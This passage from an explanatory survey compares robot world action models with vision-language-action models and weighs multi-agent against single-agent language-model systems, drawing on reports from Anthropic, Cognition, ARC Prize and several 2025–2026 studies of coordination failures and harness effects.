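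However, the robot does not need complete images of the future. Zhou and colleagues took a model that normally refines random noise into future frames in ten passes, and stopped the video network after one. The frames were still pure noise, but the network's activity while processing them supplied nearly all the benefit, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. Their own model, built on this finding, scored 79.5 percent on the altered scenes and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that generates complete frames.

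The evidence against WAMs comes mainly from comparisons between finished systems. On LIBERO-Plus, Wang and colleagues list scores of 51.5 percent for Fast-WAM and 69.2 percent for their own finished model, against 74.1 percent for a VLA called StarVLA and 84.4 percent for π0.5. Their model did worst when the camera moved (33.8 percent) or the image was noisy (39.8 percent), perhaps because it predicts nearly pixel-level details. But on six tasks with a real arm, their model succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts, compared with 66 for π0.5. These systems differ in training data as well as design, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better overall and that data matters most.

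The matched tests are better evidence on whether prediction itself helps. They show that a network trained to predict controls robots better than the same network trained on the same recordings without prediction, mainly in unfamiliar conditions. They do not show that a world action model (WAM) beats a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on more or better robot data.

### Actions that no demonstrator took

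A robot that predicts what a skilled person would do next may still predict the results of its own mistakes poorly. Yu, Yuan and colleagues tested this by returning a simulator to the same state 16 times, carrying out a different sequence of actions each time and recording the results. They then gave a model one of the sequences and checked which of the 16 recorded outcomes its predicted video resembled most. By chance, the closest match would be the correct outcome 6 percent of the time. It was correct 21 percent of the time for a model trained only on demonstrations and 71 percent of the time for one trained on alternative actions.

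Recording bad actions as well as good ones is easy in simulation, but with a real robot each bad example takes time to record and may break something.

Such recordings also made the parts easier to reuse. The researchers trained a component that converts a predicted video into movements, froze it, and paired it with video networks adapted to four new tasks. One version of the component received only the current observation, the robot's joint readings and the predicted video. It succeeded 21.5 percent of the time when trained on demonstrations alone, and 84 percent when alternative actions were added. Another version also received the instruction and past observations, and succeeded 47 percent of the time with the same added data. The extra information probably made it depend on the tasks it was trained on. As with Parnas's modules, a component was easier to reuse when it had less information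 about the rest of the system, but here it also needed broader training data.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have little memory. OpenWAM's finished model works from the current camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. Once the robot is in the next room, the model has no record that a mug it saw is still on the table. Predictions cover too short a time to make up for this. Fast-WAM predicts 32 actions ahead, which is 0.64 seconds at 50 actions per second.

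A planner that works in text can keep a list such as "plates loaded, mug still on the table". *Physical AI* adds that a useful record must distinguish an attempted grasp from a confirmed one, since a closed gripper may be empty. But in a two-part design, the fast part receives only the current subtask, not the list.

These models cover the robot's own body better. π0.5 controls two arms, their grippers, the torso and the wheels in a single chunk, so it can learn to slow the wheels while an arm holds the mug. OpenWAM's finished model represents every robot's actions as 80 numbers. Each of two arms gets 34, for its position, rotation, gripper and a hand with fingers, and the remaining 12 are for parts such as wheels. A robot with one arm and a gripper uses only ten. The shared format lets one model train on data from different robots, but it doesn't supply recordings of every combination of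 arms, fingers and wheels.

None of the 80 numbers is for speech. Gato and RT-2 could output words and movements using the same vocabulary, but only one at a time, and RT-2's developers restricted it to action tokens when it controlled a robot. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the planner can talk to the owner while the VLA moves the arm. If she asks for a warning before the robot reaches past her, the planner has to speak and send the VLA its next step at the right moments. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) takes the provisional position that WAMs do not replace VLAs and are not complete "embodied brains".

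### Which requirements the three designs meet

All three designs partly meet the requirement of one shared state. A single network uses the same images and instruction for everything it does, and in the two-part designs, the parts share whatever passes through their interface. But the shared state mostly covers what the cameras currently show. The models come closer to meeting the requirement of one action space, since the newer ones combine arm and wheel movements, though not speech.

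Only world action models (WAMs) are trained to predict the future, and even they mostly predict how a demonstration would continue. Yu, Yuan and colleagues' model, which was trained on alternative actions, is closer to P(s′|s,a), the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. But they tested it over short periods and did not use it to choose between plans.

These systems fall furthest short on the requirement for a common way of choosing between actions. They produce movements like those in their training data, without rating whether a slow trip is worse than a spilled mug. If the people in the recordings were careful with full mugs, the robot may be careful too, but its owner has no setting for how much a spill matters.

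Robots use new images to correct their next chunk of actions, and some systems also use their predictions as a check. *GameWAM* (2026) describes one, FFDC-WAM, that compares the future it predicted with what its cameras then record and adjusts its actions. Lasting corrections require further training. In a jointly trained network, training to correct a gripping error can also change the video part, but OpenWAM's results show that this sometimes makes the robot perform worse. With separate models, as in Gemini Robotics 1.5, engineers can retrain the VLA to grip mugs better without changing the planner, but the planner may then keep avoiding mugs that the arm can now carry.

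## Language models joined to tools and to other agents

Gemini Robotics 1.5 joins a planner that works in text to a second model that moves a robot's arm. Companies assemble assistants and coding agents in a similar way, except that the actions are web searches, commands and changes to files. The parts of such a system exchange nearly everything as text, so engineers can add a tool or a second agent by writing little more than a description of it. How well the parts are integrated depends on which text each part receives.

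### What surrounds the model

An *agent* in this sense is a language model that uses tools in a loop. At each turn, the model either answers or writes a request for a tool, such as a search query. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

A model's *context* is the text it reads at each turn, and its *context window* is the most text it can take in. The model's parameters stay the same while it works, so the harness has to supply anything the model should remember. *Retrieval* searches a store of documents and copies useful passages into the context. A *memory file* is text the agent saves and can reread even after the window has overflowed. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, and it has its own context.

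*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into three modules: perception, action, and an orchestrator that reasons, plans and manages memory. In some systems, a perception tool describes a picture in words, and the orchestrator receives only the description. The description can leave out information, just as the self-driving car's object list left out the pedestrian's lean. The survey concludes that systems generally do better when their main model takes in images or sound more directly, instead of having everything translated into language first.

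### One research request

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether a heat pump would cost less to run than a gas boiler, and attaches her energy bills. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that would handle the request like this:

1. A lead agent reads the question and the bills and makes a plan. It saves the plan to a memory file, because the harness cuts its context short beyond 200,000 tokens.
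2. It starts one subagent to research heat pumps and another to research boilers, with written instructions for each.
3. The subagents work at the same time. Each one searches the web, judges the results and searches again.
4. Each subagent returns its findings. The lead agent compares them and either starts more subagents or writes the report.
5. A citation agent matches the claims in the report to the sources.

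No single part has the whole picture:

| Place | What it holds | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent's context | Question, bills, plan, subagents' findings | Lead agent |
| Memory file | Plan | Lead agent |
| A subagent's context | Its instructions and all its search results | That subagent |
| Report and source documents | Conclusions and evidence | Citation agent |

Using separate subagents reduces how much the lead agent has to read. If five subagents each read 150,000 tokens and return 1,000, the lead agent reads only 5,000 tokens of findings instead of 750,000. But the lead agent then depends on the subagents to pass on everything that matters.

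Suppose the lead agent's instructions leave out how much heat the house needs. The heat pump subagent assumes a well-insulated house that needs 9,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat a year, and the boiler subagent assumes an older one that needs 13,500. Both use the same prices, 25 pence per kWh for electricity and 6 pence for gas. The heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and the boiler turns 90 percent of the gas into heat. The yearly running costs are:

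| | 9,000 kWh | 13,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | £750 | £1,125 |
| Gas boiler | £600 | £900 |

The lead agent receives annual cost estimates of £750 for the heat pump and £900 for the boiler, and reports that the heat pump saves £150 a year. But the boiler is cheaper for either of the houses the subagents assumed. Each subagent's arithmetic is correct, so checking their work separately would not reveal the error. Only the lead agent had the homeowner's bills, which would have shown how much heat she uses.

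Anthropic had a similar problem when its lead agent gave subagents short instructions. Told to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The company now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

### Anthropic and Cognition in June 2025

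Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on its internal research evaluation. In one example, the agents had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

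The post does not give the underlying scores, and the multi-agent system also used more computation. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. In the company's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from reading more. Subagents are still useful, because a single agent can read only until its context fills up.

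A day earlier, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had published a case against multi-agent systems. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The subagent building the background misinterprets its task and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the subagent building the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

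Giving both subagents the original request and the full record of the work so far would prevent the first misunderstanding, but they could still choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan concludes that agents should share full records, not just messages, and that every action carries implicit decisions that may conflict with another agent's. He recommends a single agent that works through the task in order. If its context fills up, another model can compress the history into key decisions and events, although Yan warns that this is hard to get right.

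The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that multi-agent systems work poorly for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding. Yan noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents only to answer questions, never to write code in parallel. A subagent can look up a list of board members without affecting what another subagent finds, but one that chooses a style for the bird limits what the background should look like.

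### Dividing the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups that had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of group, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In another, the agents worked alone and a program simply joined their answers. The table gives average success rates.

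| Task | One agent | With an orchestrator | Without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

With the six tasks weighted equally, single agents succeeded 45.5 percent of the time on average, and groups with an orchestrator succeeded 44 percent of the time. Groups that debated as equals did slightly better than single agents at web research (35 percent) and office work (66 percent), but much worse in Minecraft.

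The financial tasks divide well among agents, since one can read company filings while a second follows regulatory news and a third assesses the effect on operations. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes only three short steps: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft. The groups assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though the recipe was available instantly and every agent could see the inventory. As a result, they used their limited tokens on messages about work that was barely necessary.

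Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens, which makes the comparison fair but limits what it shows. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and groups with an orchestrator averaged 27.7, so 4,800 tokens allowed roughly 670 per turn for single agents and 170 for these groups. Anthropic let its groups use more tokens, as a customer with a valuable question might. The two results are compatible because a group can be worth using when it adds reading capacity, even if dividing a fixed number of tokens among several agents often worsens performance.

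The researchers mainly conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The statistical support for this is weaker than they claim. Their model has one term for the single agent's success rate and another for how that rate changes the effect of adding agents. The conclusion depends on the second term, which did not remain significant when they allowed for having only six kinds of task. The first term did, but it shows little more than that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for several. There were also exceptions in both directions. Debating agents improved results on office work, where single agents already did well, and an orchestrator worsened results on command-line tasks, where single agents did not do well.

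Their rule for choosing an arrangement does better, picking the best one for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But these combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task is much harder. The software and command-line results also rest on only 20 problems per combination of model and arrangement, so small differences in those results mean little.

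### Kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure, according to Kim and colleagues. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failures fall into three groups, and the heating question could have gone wrong in all three. The lead agent's instructions left out the size of the house, which is a failure of specification. The subagents worked from different assumptions without discovering it, which is misalignment between agents. Nobody compared the assumptions before the report went out, which is a failure of verification.

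Kim and colleagues started from these groups to make their own count of errors. Agents left out facts established earlier in about 16 to 25 percent of cases at baseline, and in 8 percent with an orchestrator. An orchestrator that collects every agent's findings can therefore repair some of the loss that comes from separate contexts. But using several agents also introduces failures that a single agent can't have, such as two agents taking the same job or one misreading another's message. These failures made up 2 percent with an orchestrator and 12 percent in a hybrid arrangement that added messages between the other agents.

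The study reports that agents working without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. The researchers derived these figures from the tokens in each record to estimate the extra work that failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Groups of agents failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### One writer with several advisers

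Yan (2026) revised his position in *Multi-Agents*, ten months after his first post. Cognition had by then used several multi-agent designs. In the ones that worked, other agents could contribute information and advice, but only one agent wrote the code.

One example is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, and about 58 percent of these bugs are severe. Yan reports that the reviewer works best if it receives none of Devin's context. It then has to work out what the program does from the code, and may flag a problem with an instruction that Devin simply followed. Its context is also shorter, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. Devin then compares the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and drops those that don't apply.

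The reviewer makes no changes that could conflict with Devin's, so this need not contradict Yan's principle of sharing full records. The reviewer serves the same purpose as a second model of the road in a self-driving car. Yan argues that using one model in both roles does not bias the reviewer towards its own code. That may be too optimistic, because two copies of a model can miss the same bugs as a result of their shared training, and the number of bugs found does not measure how many both copies miss.

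In a second design, the agent doing the work can consult a stronger model. The first attempt worked poorly because the weaker model was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. When advice depended on a file the weaker model had never opened, the stronger model tended to guess at the contents instead of asking for the file. Pairing two leading models, Claude and GPT, worked better, with each handling the kinds of problem it was best at. Yan notes that Anthropic has begun testing a similar design in which its smaller models can consult its larger ones.

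Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other Devins. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed orders about code they had not read, wrongly assumed that the other agents shared their knowledge, and did not pass on one agent's discoveries to the rest. Each problem took dedicated work to reduce. The assumption of shared knowledge is especially relevant here because it means an agent may act as though a central state exists when it doesn't.

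Large parallel coding projects have also succeeded, including a web browser of 200,000 lines and a C compiler of 100,000. Yan attributes this to simple criteria that a program could check. A compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, so the test can expose conflicting decisions without anyone having to foresee them. His account comes from a company that sells such agents, and he gives no controlled comparison of the designs.

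Controlled tests with newer models are scarce. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that jointly developed web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept growing. Because this result measures only token use, it does not establish that eight agents build the best application. Kim and colleagues also checked their predictions against newer models they had left out of their calculations. For groups of agents, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average, but the check covered only web research.

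### One model in two harnesses

The software around a single agent can matter as much as the number of agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's model from September 2026. On the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of about $26,000. On a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000.

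The harnesses differ in what they carry from one step to the next. The standard harness keeps the notes the model chooses to write. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations to fit in the context window. Suppose Astra has worked out that a red tile opens a door twenty moves away but hasn't written this down. It may have to work it out again on the standard harness, while the second harness can carry the conclusion over. On the games Astra solved with both, the second harness used 49 percent fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

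The two headline runs also used different reasoning settings, and the run with the lower setting scored higher. Astra still scored 96.7 percent on OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain probably comes from how the harness keeps the rest of the record, but the published scores don't separate the effects of the two features.

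They also do not show that the harness solved the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The features raised Sol's score from 7.8 percent on the standard harness to about 23 percent, far below what Astra achieved without either feature. A good record helps a model much more if the model can use it. Similarly, most of the models in Qian and colleagues' study gained nothing from an exact simulator.

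The gap also does not show how Astra compares with other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 percent, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had made the same comparison itself, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. Every game also has fixed rules and a fixed set of moves, so near-perfect play does not show that the model could manage a task whose conditions change while it works.

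Astra's notes during the games bear more directly on world models. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A rule about what happens when a block meets a wall, for example, predicts the result of an action, much as Shakey's action descriptions did, but Astra's programmers did not have to supply it. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which is consistent with planning from such rules instead of trying moves at random. ARC Prize's observation does not establish that the rules caused the good moves. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in Astra's notes and checking whether its play changed to match.

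### General ability from separate services

Some researchers expect collections of limited systems to become generally capable without a central component. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to perform any task through many services, each with a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could extend itself to tasks that none of the existing services can do. No service would need a model of everything or goals beyond its own job.

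In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind explored the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general by itself. They present this as a risk to prepare for rather than a design they recommend, because a group of agents may do harm that testing each one separately would not reveal. They propose keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

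The main objection to dividing work among separate services is that something must then decide what each service needs to know about the others. Kim and colleagues' Minecraft results show how much this extra work can hurt performance when every step depends on the last. If customers prefer whichever system finishes such tasks fastest, companies have a reason to merge services into one agent, even if separate ones would be easier to control. Drexler's services can include one that coordinates the rest, but for closely linked tasks it would need to know so much about the other services that it would start to resemble the general agent he hoped to avoid.

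Today's systems only partly fit Drexler's picture. Their search engines and databases are separate services in his sense, but the lead agent, subagents and citation agent in Anthropic's system are all Claude models with different instructions. Most of the general ability is therefore in the models rather than in how they are connected. This could change if specialised models became much cheaper or better than general ones.

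### Agents under one shared model

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, propose the reverse. Their agents are subordinate to a single explicit model of the world, which records what exists, what state it is in and what anyone may do. They define a world as

W = (E, R, S, A, T, C),

where E is the set of entities, R the relations between them, S the possible states, A the permitted actions, T the transition from one state to the next after an action, and C the rules that forbid some states and transitions. T plays the part of a world model in the sense used here.

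In a clinic, for example, the entities might include patients, doctors and appointment times. An agent could book an appointment only through a declared action, which the system would refuse if the time was taken. Every agent that looked up the schedule would then find the new booking, so two agents could not plan around different versions of a doctor's afternoon, whereas the heating subagents planned around different versions of the house. Language models would read extracts from this record and request actions, but could not change it in any other way.

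A second layer holds probabilities that the system learns from the record, such as how often patients miss early appointments. New events update only the relations they affect. All the agents use this layer, so what the system learns from one agent's bookings is available to the agent that plans staffing. In theory, the idea comes closer to meeting the five requirements than anything else in this section.

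As with Shakey's list of statements, someone must also decide in advance what the record can express. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina accept this limitation. They say the design suits businesses, hospitals and financial systems, where the categories are explicit and change slowly, the rules are written down and the state can be inspected. They consider it poorly suited to driving in open traffic and to robots in unfamiliar rooms, where perception is most of the difficulty, and unsuitable for exploratory work that has no settled categories yet. Open-ended research requests often belong to this last group, because part of the work is finding out which facts matter.

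Errors in a single record also spread to every agent, a problem that Mobileye's independent estimates are meant to prevent in a car. The learned layer responds too slowly for fast control, and it could grow unmanageably large, so experts must choose in advance which relations it should look for. The authors have built clinic, car loan and greenhouse systems on their platform, Ontobox, and say these confirm that the design is practical. They report no measurements and no comparison with ordinary agents, so it remains unknown whether the shared model reduces mistakes enough to justify the work of building it.

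### How far a shared context meets the requirements

A single agent with one context nearly meets the requirement of one shared state, because it works from the same text whether it is searching, writing or running a program. But that text may contain outdated findings or lose details when software compresses it, and the state then has the same faults. Subagents split the state across separate contexts. Copying the full record to each subagent gives them all the same starting point, but five copies of a 100,000-token record total 500,000 tokens before any subagent has begun, and the copies diverge from the first action onwards.

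An agent's action space consists of its tools and every request it can make of them. In a group, each agent has its own action space, and two agents may edit the same file without either having considered how the edits would combine. Cognition's rule of allowing only one writer removes this conflict but also prevents parallel writing.

A context does not predict anything by itself, but the language model may predict what a command will do. Astra's rules show that the model can write such predictions down for later steps to use, although those rules covered one game at a time. The model also has to choose between actions using its own judgement, because no part of these systems measures delay, token cost and wrong answers on a common scale. Early versions of Anthropic's agents judged the effort a question needed so poorly that they started 50 subagents for simple ones. The company added rules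 to the instructions that called for one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

Corrections reach some parts of the system quickly. If the homeowner says that her house needs 13,500 kWh, the lead agent can use that figure in everything it does from then on. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, subagents already at work could not, because the lead agent had to wait for them to finish and could not redirect them. Longer-lasting corrections go into shared text. Anthropic had one agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. Such a correction helps every agent that reads it, but it leaves the model unchanged, so an agent without it can repeat the old mistakes.
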